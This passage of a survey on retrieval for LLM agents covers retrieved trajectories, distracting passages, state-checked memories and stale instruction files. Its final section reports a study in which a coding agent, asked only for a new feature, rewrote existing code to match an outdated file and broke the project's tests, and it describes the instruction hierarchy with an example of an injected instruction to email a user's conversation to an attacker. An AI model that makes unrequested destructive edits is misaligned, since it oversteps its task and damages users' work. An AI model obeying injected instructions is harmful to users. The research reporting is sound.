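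Retrieving more trajectories did not always help. On ScienceWorld, Ministral's success rate rose from 10.4% without retrieval to 34.7% with two trajectories, but was 33.6% with four. Their format could matter even more than their number. On ALFWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B completed 83.6% of tasks with four trajectories in JSON, but 1.5% with four in plain text.

The next table shows Ministral's success on the hard ALFWorld tasks, averaged over three runs. Without retrieval, it completed none of them.

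| Trajectories in the store | When it searched | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard tasks | Once | 33.9% | 48.1% | 65.0% |
| Easy and hard tasks | Every step | 34.0% | 48.4% | 55.7% |
| Hard tasks only | Once | 33.9% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Hard tasks only | Every step | 39.9% | 48.1% | 65.6% |
| Easy tasks only | Once | 5.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| Easy tasks only | Every step | 4.4% | 6.6% | 9.3% |

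Having the right kind of task in the store mattered far more than searching repeatedly. With four trajectories and the full store, searching at every step lowered success on hard tasks from 65.03% to 55.74%, a drop of about six tasks. Success on easy tasks rose by seven points, so the overall result barely changed.

Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the loss came from "context churn". When the agent searches again, its past actions stay in the prompt, but new results replace the trajectories that prompted them. For example, an agent might go to the microwave because a retrieved trajectory showed an apple being heated there. If the next search replaces that trajectory, the agent is at the microwave without the example it was following, and its next action depends more heavily on the new results. On this account, searching again helps only if the new results are relevant enough to outweigh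 the disruption.

Ministral's results fit this explanation. When the store held only hard tasks, success did not fall, even though the retrieved text still changed at every step. Success fell when the search could also return easy tasks. Many household tasks begin with finding an object and picking it up, so a partial attempt at heating something can resemble an attempt at cleaning it.

Relevance is only part of the explanation. Of the six other models tested with four trajectories and the full store, five also did worse on hard tasks when they searched at every step, by between 1.6 and 21.3 points. Five of the six did worse even when the store held only hard tasks. With 61 tasks, any one of these results could be chance, but together they suggest that constantly replacing examples is harmful in itself. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that ExpeL did worse when it chose examples by the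 agent's latest thought. Dynamic retrieval is also slower, because the model must reprocess the changed prompt after each search.

### Training a model to use retrieved trajectories

Ferraz and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to use retrieved trajectories better. They fine-tuned four models on only successful attempts at easy tasks, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In one version, called ExpRAG-LoRA, each training prompt included two retrieved trajectories. The table shows success on the hard ALFWorld tasks. Agents that used retrieval received two trajectories through static retrieval.

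| Model | Retrieval, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, no retrieval | Fine-tuning, with retrieval added afterwards | ExpRAG-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5% | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 54.1% | 23.0% | 68.9% | 91.8% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, Ministral completed 98.6% of the easy tasks but generalized poorly to the hard ones. With ExpRAG-LoRA, it did almost as well on easy tasks and far better on hard ones, which suggests that it had learned to follow the retrieved examples. On ScienceWorld's hard tasks, ExpRAG-LoRA raised Ministral's success rate to 42.2%, from 15.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, but did not improve Gemma's.

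These results depend on the store having trajectories of the hard tasks. The model had not trained on such tasks, but an expert had already attempted them. The researchers therefore tested the fine-tuned Ministral with less suitable stores, again on hard tasks:

| Trajectories in the store | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attempts at hard tasks | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| Five expert attempts per type of hard task | 83.6% | 54.7% |
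| A stronger model's attempts at hard tasks | 90.2% | 38.0% |
| Expert attempts at easy tasks only | 41.5% | 9.4% |
| The agent's own first attempts | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| Its own first attempts and expert attempts at hard tasks | 93.4% | 29.7% |
| Its own first attempts and five expert attempts per type | 70.5% | 14.1% |
| None | 30.6% | 3.1% |

The relevance of the stored examples mattered more than their number. On ALFWorld, an agent retrieving from 15 expert trajectories of hard tasks succeeded twice as often as one retrieving from 1,748 trajectories of easy tasks.

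Storing the agent's own first attempts had mixed effects. All 61 attempts on ALFWorld had failed, yet storing them doubled the success rate compared with having no store. A failed attempt in the same room may still show where the objects are. These attempts probably came from the model before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model completes about 31% of the tasks without a store.

On ScienceWorld, 62 of the agent's 64 first attempts failed. Adding all 64 to the store of expert trajectories lowered the success rate from 47.9% to 29.7% with the full expert set, and from 54.7% to 14.1% with the small set. The search method is a likely cause, because the agent's earlier attempt has the same task description as the query. It therefore ranks at or near the top and can take one of only two places in the prompt.

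Training with retrieval can also make a model dependent on it. With an empty store, the ExpRAG-LoRA version of Ministral completed 3.1% of ScienceWorld's hard tasks, compared with 14.6% for the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Letting the agent decide when to search

An agent can also search only when it needs help. In MemHarness, Wu and colleagues prompt the ALFWorld agent to search its memory when it is uncertain how to proceed. The agent writes one query, reads the results and takes an action in its next response.

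*ExpSeek* (2026) measures a web agent's uncertainty by the entropy of its output and gives it advice when the entropy is high. Compared with this method, giving advice by a fixed rule from the first step took 1.7 times as many steps and 2.6 times as long on GAIA. Having another model judge when the agent needed help took fewer steps than the fixed rule, but more than twice as long as the entropy method. If an agent is confident but wrong, however, an entropy trigger would give it no advice, and SAGA's thresholds would withhold the principles that might correct its plan.

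The agent in *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to learn when to search and what to ask. It searches with the action RETRIEVE($q_t$), where $q_t$ is a query it writes. During training, the system continues the same attempt both with and without the search. The agent gets a reward for the query if the search leads to a better or more efficient result, and a penalty if the search doesn't help.

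In the potato example, a query about why heating failed would probably be rewarded, while "help with kitchen tasks" would probably be penalized. This method directly measures whether a retrieved item helped, which is often impossible to determine from ordinary logs. But it requires an environment that can be reset to the same point for another attempt, so it suits simulators better than live systems that send emails or make payments.

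*ExpWeaver* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removes the written query. It searches for similar stored experiences using the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally before each token. It then mixes the results into the hidden state, so they take up no space in the prompt. It outperformed the other methods on 12 of 13 tasks, but these covered only question answering, coding, scientific prediction and recommendation. Errors are also harder to investigate because developers have no query to read.

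### When the query contains a wrong assumption

When an agent writes its own query, its mistaken beliefs can become search terms. Suppose the agent with the potato wrongly assumes that it should use the stove and drafts the plan "heat the potato on the stove burner". The retrieval layer adds this plan to the query, so the search favours records about stoves, such as one about putting a pan on a burner. The planner then takes these records as support for using the stove, although they rank highly only because the plan mentioned stoves.

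A simplified example shows how adding the plan to the query can change the ranking. The task description has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a record about microwaves has (1, 0), and a record about stoves has (0, 1). The task's cosine similarity is 0.8 with the microwave record and 0.6 with the stove record, so the microwave record ranks first. If the plan has the vector (0, 1) and adding it to the query sums the two vectors, the query becomes (0.8, 1.6). Its similarity is then 0.45 with the microwave record and 0.89 with the stove record, so the wrong record ranks first even though the stored records haven't changed.

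Evidence from related settings suggests this risk is real. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies confirmation bias in how language models choose what to test. It builds on an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. Many proposed only sets that fitted their first guess. An agent that searches only for ways to carry out its plan makes a similar mistake, because it never looks for evidence that the plan is wrong.

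*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested search agents that were given a wrong answer before they began searching. The researchers built collections of pages that supported the wrong answer and the correct one equally. Accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points, mostly because agents gave the wrong answer rather than an uncertain one. The effect varied widely between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss.

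The search may account for only part of this drop, because an agent may trust an answer that a user suggested, whatever it finds later. The search engine also ranked pages by the same words that distinguished the two sides, so the researchers could not separate a preference for supporting evidence from simple repetition of the planted words. Either one can still lead a retrieval layer to return text that favours the wrong answer.

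These agents were answering questions rather than carrying out plans. No published study appears to measure how often a wrong assumption in a planning agent's draft leads it to retrieve text that supports the assumption, or how many tasks fail as a result. SAGA would be a good system to test. Researchers could plant errors in its one-sentence plans and compare searches with and without the plan in the query.

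## Close matches that do not apply to the task

A search can return a record that closely matches the query but doesn't apply. Descriptions of two kitchen scenes may share nearly every word and differ only in whether the agent is already holding something, which determines whether it can pick up a potato. Holding nothing is an applicability condition here, something that must be true now for the retrieved procedure to work. A similarity score gives it no special weight. Ferraz and colleagues tested mismatched stores that held the wrong type of task, but a record of the right type can also fail if such a condition isn't met.

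### A pickup that fails

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Its system, WorldEvolver, gives the agent a world model, which is a language model that predicts what the agent will observe after a given action. The agent drafts an action, reads the prediction, and keeps or changes the draft. Before predicting, the world model reads the five most similar past actions, each with the observations before and after it.

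WorldEvolver measures similarity with the Jaccard score, which is the number of distinct words that two actions share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

One ALFWorld task was to put two soap bottles in a cart, and the world model had to predict the result of "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1". The search returned these five actions. The formula gives their scores if each number counts as a word.

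| Retrieved action | What happened then | Score |
|---|---|---|
| take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1 | The agent picked up the bottle | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| go to garbagecan 1 | It saw a paper towel roll and soap bottle 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| examine sinkbasin 1 | It saw a bar of soap | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| go to shelf 1 | It saw soap bottle 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| go to shelf 2 | It saw nothing | 1/9 = 0.11 |

The model predicted that the agent would pick up soap bottle 2. The environment returned "Nothing happens".

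The retrieved records were accurate and on topic. One showed a successful pickup of a soap bottle, and another showed that the second bottle was in the garbage can. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the action failed. The agent may still have been carrying the first bottle, since ALFWorld lets an agent hold only one object at a time, or it may have been standing somewhere else. The search compared only the wording of the actions, which doesn't include what the agent was holding or where it was standing.

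Comparing more text doesn't clearly solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested a search that compared the full situation as well as the action. On ALFWorld, its top result was right 52.9% of the time, against 78.3% for the search on actions alone. Descriptions of the situation are long and repetitive, so they can obscure the few words that matter. But the full-situation search used embeddings and the other used word overlap, so the extra text may not account for the whole difference.

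Bad predictions can make an agent perform worse than it would with none. GPT-5.4-mini solved 66 of 134 ALFWorld tasks without a world model, given five attempts at each. It solved 56 with predictions based on the full-situation search, and 58 with all of WorldEvolver's predictions. When WorldEvolver withheld its lowest-confidence predictions, the agent solved 68, which is too close to 66 to count as an improvement.

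Many wrong predictions are harmless in a simulator. An agent that fails to pick up a bottle, for example, loses one step and can try something else. In a test with a smaller model, clearing WorldEvolver's memory between ScienceWorld trajectories cut the share of exactly correct predictions from 51.6% to 20.7%. But clearing it between tasks lowered planning success by only about one point.

### The distracting effect

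A distractor is an item that resembles the query but doesn't help with the task. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such passages mislead a model. They gave the model a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, and told it to answer only from the passage or else output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

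$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P_{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

The distracting effect of a passage that doesn't contain the answer is the probability that the model answers from it instead of abstaining. If the model abstains with probability 0.9, the effect is 0.1, and if it abstains with probability 0.05, the effect is 0.95.

The researchers used four sets of factual questions, a Wikipedia search and seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They discarded any passage that stated or implied the correct answer, so all the passages they scored were irrelevant.

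Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those lower down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the top results by relevance, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues argue that an irrelevant passage ranks highly because its features mislead the search system, and that the same features can mislead the model that reads it. A better search may therefore return fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones that remain are harder to recognise.

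One question was when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the answer was April 2005. The search also found a passage about a later dubbed version, which began on the same network on September 29, 2007. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 on all seven models. When Llama-3.2-3B received it along with the correct passage, the model gave the 2007 date.

To measure how distractors change accuracy, the researchers added them to prompts that already contained the right passage. Weak distractors (effect below 0.2) lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and strong ones (effect above 0.8) lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, lost the least accuracy from strong distractors.

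These experiments covered only question answering, with models that are now old. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that their score could apply to other tasks, but a plan would need a different test. A careful reader can tell from the *One Piece* passage alone that it doesn't answer the question. The soap bottle records don't show that the pickup will fail, because that depends on the state of the room.

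### Searching a large collection of skills

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested agents that have to find their own skills. They argue that SkillsBench, the benchmark of tasks with expert-written skills, makes this too easy. Its flood task gives the agent one skill that explains how to download the river data, another with the address of the flood thresholds, and a third with code for counting flood days. Together, these come close to a complete solution.

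The researchers collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and added the expert-written ones. They measured recall, the share of the right skills that a search returned. The simplest method used the task description as a single fixed query. In the other methods, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own queries, inspected the results and searched again.

| Search method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
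| One fixed query, by meaning | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Repeated queries, by keyword | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Repeated queries, by meaning | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Repeated queries, both methods, names and descriptions only | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Repeated queries, both methods, full text included | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

Repeated searching helped a lot, but even the best method left about a third of the right skills out of its top five results. Searching the full text added little to searching names and descriptions.

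Liu and colleagues then had three models attempt 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times each, under increasingly realistic conditions:

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right ones, with orders to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| The right ones, to load if it chooses | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Five it found itself, with the right ones in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
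| Five it found itself, with the right ones removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

In another condition, the agent had all the right skills plus enough similar ones to bring the total to five. Claude's pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%, while Qwen's rose slightly, from 31.6% to 33.7%.

Much of Claude's loss came from skills it never loaded. It loaded all the right skills in 49% of attempts when they were the only ones available, but in 31% when similar ones were also available. An agent chooses skills by their names and descriptions, so a close match can do harm just by making the right skill harder to pick out. Loading skills was not enough on its own. Kimi loaded at least one in 86% of attempts, compared with Claude's 62%, but did no better when told to load them all.

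With only general-purpose skills to choose from, Claude finished three points above its baseline, while Kimi and Qwen finished below theirs. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. That is plausible, but out of 252 attempts per condition, Kimi passed only five fewer than its baseline and Qwen two fewer, which could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that the benefit of skills disappears without the right ones, since Claude passed about 43 fewer attempts than it did with those loaded.

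### Rewriting skills to fit the task

Liu and colleagues tried two ways to recover the lost performance. In the first, the agent reads the task and the skills it has retrieved, attempts a solution, and judges the result without access to the benchmark's tests. It then writes a new set of skills for that task, keeping what helped and combining material from several sources, and starts the task over with the new skills. The table shows pass rates before and after this rewriting, including on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no expert-written skills.

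| Where the agent searched | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, right skills in the collection | 40.1% → 48.2% | 33.5% → 26.7% | 26.7% → 30.8% |
| SkillsBench, right skills removed | 38.4% → 37.9% | 19.8% → 23.1% | 19.7% → 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.4% → 65.5% | 50.6% → 56.2% | 44.2% → 49.1% |

Rewriting recovered most of the performance Claude had lost by having to search, but only when the right skills were in the collection. The practice attempt that the agent gets before rewriting probably doesn't explain the gain by itself, because Claude got the same practice when the right skills were missing and its pass rate didn't rise.

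Another model, GPT-5.4, rated from 1 to 5 how well each set of retrieved skills covered its task. Average ratings were at least 3.83 in the first and third rows of the table and at most 3.49 in the second. Liu and colleagues therefore say that rewriting amplifies the quality of the retrieved skills but does not add new knowledge. Rewriting can also lower scores, as it did for Kimi in the first row, by 6.8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that Kimi misjudged which skills were useful. If so, the rewriting would have built that error into its instructions.

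The second method improved each skill separately, without knowledge of the task, so an improved skill might still not suit it. A model wrote test requests for each skill, ran an agent on them with and without the skill, and revised the skill based on the comparison. This can be done in advance, but the gains were smaller. Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 42.0% when the collection included the right skills, and fell from 38.4% to 37.4% when it didn't.

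### Setting aside irrelevant passages

A separate model can judge the relevance of search results before the main model reads them. Luo, Wu and Feng (2026) use this approach in *D²PLAN* for questions that take several searches to answer. They attributed 63% of failures in the systems they examined to "reasoning hijacking by peripheral evidence", in which a model treats a distractor as valid evidence or fails to search again after finding nothing useful.

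D²Plan splits the work between two models. The Reasoner breaks the question into sub-questions and searches for each in turn. The Purifier reads the search results and judges whether they help with the current sub-question. If they do, it extracts the useful part. Otherwise, it reports that they don't help and gives a short summary, and the Reasoner can rewrite the query or revise the plan. The researchers trained the Purifier on 11,255 examples from a stronger model.

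For a fair comparison, they trained a separate Reasoner on unprocessed search results and tested it with and without the Purifier. With the Purifier, accuracy on FRAMES, a set of difficult multi-step questions, rose from 27.2% to 29.5%. The gain was largest on questions that needed five or more steps, where correct answers rose from 12 to 19 out of 92. The Purifier also cut the text in the Reasoner's context by nearly two thirds, so the gain may come partly from shorter prompts.

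Luo and colleagues tested only question answering, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The Purifier tests whether a record is relevant, but not whether it applies to the task. It would rightly keep the record of the first soap bottle, which is relevant to picking up the second. Filters that check a record's source or its agreement with other records would keep it too, because it is genuine and correct.

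### Comparing memories with the current state

A search layer can catch this kind of mismatch if it keeps track of the agent's situation. Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, describe an ALFWorld agent that records where it is, what it is holding, which containers are open and where it last saw each object. A simple program updates this record from the environment's messages without using a language model. For example, after "You pick up the potato", the program changes the hand's recorded state from empty to full.

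Each stored memory includes the goal and the state at the time. RPMS first retrieves memories with a similar goal, then removes those recorded with the hand in a different condition. If $h_m$ is what the agent was holding in the memory and $h_t$ is what it is holding now, a memory passes only if

$$h_m = \varnothing \iff h_t = \varnothing,$$

where $\varnothing$ means an empty hand. Suppose the agent in the soap bottle task was still holding the first bottle. The memory of taking that bottle from the shelf began with an empty hand, so RPMS would remove it. If the agent was instead standing in the wrong place, the memory would pass, because the filter doesn't compare locations.

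RPMS also puts hand-written rules in the prompt, such as that the agent must be holding an object at the microwave to heat it. RPMS deletes a memory if it recommends an action that breaks a rule, and adds a warning if the action only might break one.

The agent gathered 233 memories from 140 training tasks and then attempted the 134 unseen tasks once each. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the results were:

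| Version | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rules nor memories | 48 | 35.8% |
| Memories only | 55 | 41.0% |
| Rules only | 68 | 50.7% |
| Both, conflicts left alone | 64 | 47.8% |
| Both, with warnings | 71 | 53.0% |
| Both, with deletions | 74 | 55.2% |
| Both, with deletions and warnings | 80 | 59.7% |

Adding memories to the rules did not improve results until RPMS resolved the conflicts between the two. On their own, memories raised success on simple placing tasks from 8 to 17 out of 24, but lowered it from 10 to 2 out of 18 on tasks that required examining an object under a lamp. The full system solved 12 of the 18 lamp tasks.

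Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to unfiltered memories. However, the state filter was apparently on in the memories-only condition, since switching it off lowered the score by a further 3.7 points. Checking what the agent was holding was therefore not enough to prevent the drop, and the rules seem to account for most of the recovery. In the full system, switching the filter off lowered the score by 6.0 points, or eight tasks.

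The evidence is stronger for rules than for memories. The gain from rules alone is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Adding memories with warnings solved only three more tasks than rules alone (p = 0.78), and the researchers ran no significance test on the version that solved 80 tasks. Stronger models also benefited from the full system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 86.6% to 98.5%, though the results don't show how much of that gain came from the filter.

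### Requirements written into each record

*RPMS* uses the same check for every memory, but different actions depend on different facts. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiExp*, store the conditions with the advice. A model divides past attempts into subgoals and writes an entry with four fields for each useful lesson. An entry for the potato task might read:

```
SUBGOAL:   heat the potato
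REQUIRES:  the potato is in hand; the agent is at the microwave
POLICY:    use the heat command; do not put the potato down first
PRODUCES:  the potato is hot
```

During a new task, the agent keeps a list of facts that its observations support, called the Task State. It retrieves the three entries whose subgoals best match the current one and checks them in order of similarity. With $S$ for the Task State, $R$ for an entry's requirements and $P$ for its result, the agent may use the entry only if

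$$S \models R \quad \text{and} \quad S \not\models P.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "supports". The first condition rejects advice that cannot work yet, and the second rejects advice for a step that is already complete. If no entry passes, the agent acts without one.

After acting, the agent checks whether the expected result occurred and adds it to the Task State only if the evidence supports it. That result can then meet a condition of another entry. For example, once the agent confirms that it picked up the potato, "the potato is in hand" becomes true, and the agent can use the heating entry when it reaches the microwave.

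Gu and colleagues tested each check on EB-Habitat, a simulated home in which agents find and move objects. They built each set of entries from 200 tasks and tested it on another 100, rotating until they had tested on all 300. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| Version | All 300 tasks | 50 longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No stored experience | 50.0% | 40% |
| Most similar entry, no checks | 58.3% | 46% |
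| Check of results only | 56.7% | 40% |
| Check of requirements only | 64.3% | 58% |
| Both checks | 68.0% | 70% |

Similar entries helped even without checks, and also checking requirements solved another 18 tasks. Checking results helped only when combined with checking requirements, presumably because a confirmed result matters most when the next choice depends on it.

The full system solved 62 tasks that the agent had failed without experience, and failed eight that it had solved. It also made more than twice as many model calls and used about twice as many tokens. Some of the gain may come from this extra reasoning about the situation, though the version that checked only results also made extra calls and did not improve.

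### When the agent misjudges its state

Both systems depend on an accurate record of the current state. If RPMS records the agent's hand as empty while the agent is holding a potato, its filter wrongly removes memories that begin with an object in hand and keeps those that begin with an empty hand.

Suppose 60 of every 100 retrieved memories suit the agent's true state. The next table shows what such a filter would let through, assuming errors in the state are unrelated to which memories the search returns.

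| How often the recorded state is right | Suitable memories admitted | Unsuitable memories admitted | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57 | 2 | 97% |
| 80% | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 60% |

At 50%, the filter is no better than having none, and it discards half the good advice. Real errors also tend to persist. Yuan and colleagues use the term "state drift" for a growing gap between what the agent believes and the true state. They describe a cycle in which drift leads the agent to try impossible actions, the environment returns only "Nothing happens", and this uninformative message makes the agent's beliefs even less accurate.

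In one of their successful runs, the agent had to put a hot apple in the fridge. It first tried to open the fridge without walking over to it, and nothing happened. It wrongly concluded that the fridge was already open and tried to take an apple from it. Nothing happened again, so it decided that the apple wasn't there. The agent recovered because it looked on the countertop next and found an apple. Its prompt had included a rule that "Nothing happens" means the action's conditions were not met.

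The tracking program in RPMS is less prone to this, because it changes the record only when a message matches a known pattern. This works well in ALFWorld, which has a small set of fixed messages. Websites and real kitchens have no such set, so a model has to interpret the observations.

*EmbodiExp* takes that approach, with some precautions. The model must cite the observation behind each fact, and it may not assume that an action worked just because the agent attempted it. If it cannot tell whether a requirement holds, it must reject the entry. When the model is uncertain, the agent therefore loses some useful advice but isn't exposed to bad advice. The model can still accept a bad entry if it is confident but wrong. The same model also keeps the state, checks the requirements and verifies the results, so one misreading can affect all three.

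The method still helped where the state was harder to judge. On VIGIL, a benchmark that provides camera images but doesn't report whether an action succeeded, stored experience raised the number of completed tasks from 79 to 102 out of 250. But neither team tested its filter with deliberately false states, so their ablations don't show how quickly the benefit shrinks as errors become more common.

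Checking against a correct state also misses any condition that nobody recorded. In ALFWorld, RPMS checks only the agent's hand. In EmbodiExp, a model writes the requirements from past attempts, so it may leave out a condition that held in all of them.

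## Instructions and documents that have gone out of date

Stale content is material that was correct when written but no longer is. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) explains how a true description becomes a false instruction, using the example of a project whose notes contain the line "Use print() for progress messages". When a developer wrote the line, it described the code, because every module printed its messages. The team later switched to a logging library and forgot the line. It still reads as a command, and an agent that obeys it writes code that no longer matches the project.

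Most of the measurements come from coding agents. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI read an instruction file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that covers a project's layout, commands and conventions. They load this file at the start of every session without searching for it, so a stale line reaches the model even when it is irrelevant to the task. A retrieved document reaches the model only if the search selects it, usually as tool output. Error rates measured with loaded files therefore don't transfer directly to retrieved documents.

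*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code, which looked up 34 specification documents as needed. Out-of-date specifications were the system's main source of failure. One combat specification still named data fields that the project had replaced, so the agent sent damage calculations through outdated code. The result looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Similarity search gives little protection against this, because an old document about combat matches a question about combat as well as a current one does.

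### How common stale files are

In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 441 company repositories (project folders with their full history of changes) and found that teams never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first adding them. Untouched files may still be accurate, so this figure doesn't measure how many are out of date.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. The checker flags names of functions, files or libraries that were in the code when the instruction file first appeared but have since been removed. It flagged at least one reference in 23.0% of the repositories, but only 1.27% of the 18,048 references it could verify. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and judged 32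 genuine, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear.

The checker also misses references that developers added in later edits, and it cannot test most conventions. A rule about rounding prices, for example, may not mention anything that could disappear from the code. The true share of repositories with stale instructions could therefore be higher or lower than 23%.

### When the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu measured what agents do with a stale convention. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The existing code consistently used one convention, and the instruction file prescribed another. Each feature required four or five choices between the code's way and the file's way. These choices were of 16 kinds, such as how to report progress or store amounts of money. For each kind, the code and the file swapped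 conventions in some projects, so a model's general preference for one convention could not explain the results.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each attempted every project twice under two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

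| Agent and condition | Choices matching the code | Runs that named a conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code | Runs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI, without the sentence | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 | 63 of 80 |
| Codex CLI, with the sentence | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |

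Without the sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices followed the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. With it, 91.4% matched the code.

Claude Code named the conflict in all but one of its runs without the sentence, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it listed existing modules that used logging and described them as going against CLAUDE.md, treating the code as wrong rather than the file. That is a reasonable guess, since an outdated rule looks just like a new rule that hasn't been applied to the code yet.

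Codex CLI sometimes acted on the same guess. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, where the user had asked only for a new feature, it replaced a set of named values called Column with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import Column.

### The instruction hierarchy

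Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, a ranking that developers train into models as a defence against prompt injection. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed ranking the system message first, the user's messages second and tool outputs last. In its example, a user asks for a basketball score. One search result contains the score, and another contains an instruction to email the user's conversation to an attacker. The model should use the score and ignore the instruction.

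OpenAI has since added a level for developers between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the current rule formally. The model starts with every response it could give, a set called $F_0$, and works down the ranks from the top. If $A_i$ contains the responses that obey the instructions at rank $i$, the responses still allowed after that rank are

$$F_i = \begin{cases} A_i \cap F_{i-1} & \text{when the two sets share a response,} \\ F_{i-1} & \text{when they share none.} \end{cases}$$

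A model should follow an instruction only if it can also satisfy every instruction ranked above it. Training on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of this behaviour from 84.1% to 94.1%, so developers have good reason to keep the ranking.

Claude Code and Codex CLI insert the instruction file into a user message, while existing code reaches the model as tool output when the agent opens a file. According to Xu and Wu, a defence against text planted in files therefore gives a stale rule priority over the working code that contradicts it. Their extra sentence works because it also arrives as an instruction and specifically addresses this conflict.

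The stale file and its position were the same in both conditions, so the experiment shows that the sentence changes the outcome. It does not show that the hierarchy caused the original behaviour. Xu and Wu did not test whether the source matters, which they could have done by delivering the stale rule as tool output or the code as a user message.

A simpler explanation also fits: the agent may use print() because it obeys the only instruction it has, whether or not it ranks its sources. Existing code is not an instruction, and it adds no constraint under the formal rule above, since one module can log its messages while others print theirs. Running GPT-5 Mini on these projects before and after Guo and colleagues' training would help separate the two explanations.

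An earlier experiment also casts doubt on the idea that a text's source determines whether agents follow it. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, put coding rules in an ordinary project file called STYLE.md and had agents reread it during their tasks. The rules therefore probably reached the model as tool output, just as the code did. Yet in all 39 trials, agents followed the rules wherever the code contradicted them, even when the rules prescribed worse practice. The instruction to read the file may have given it the user's authority, but the researchers say their design cannot separate the effect of authority from that of the text's form or the reading order. The result suggests that a stale retrieved document can override the evidence even when it arrives through the lowest-ranked source.

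The source of an instruction seems to matter when it conflicts with another. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models on coding tasks and found that, overall, the models followed rules in system prompts, project files and user messages over rules in tool and skill descriptions. An outdated skill may therefore do less harm when a current project file contradicts it.

### When the document is right and the code is wrong

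Xu and Wu's sentence relies on the code being up to date. Suppose a shop's old code stores prices as floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors, and the team has just added a rule to store prices as whole cents. An agent with the sentence in its instructions would probably keep using floating-point numbers because the existing code does.

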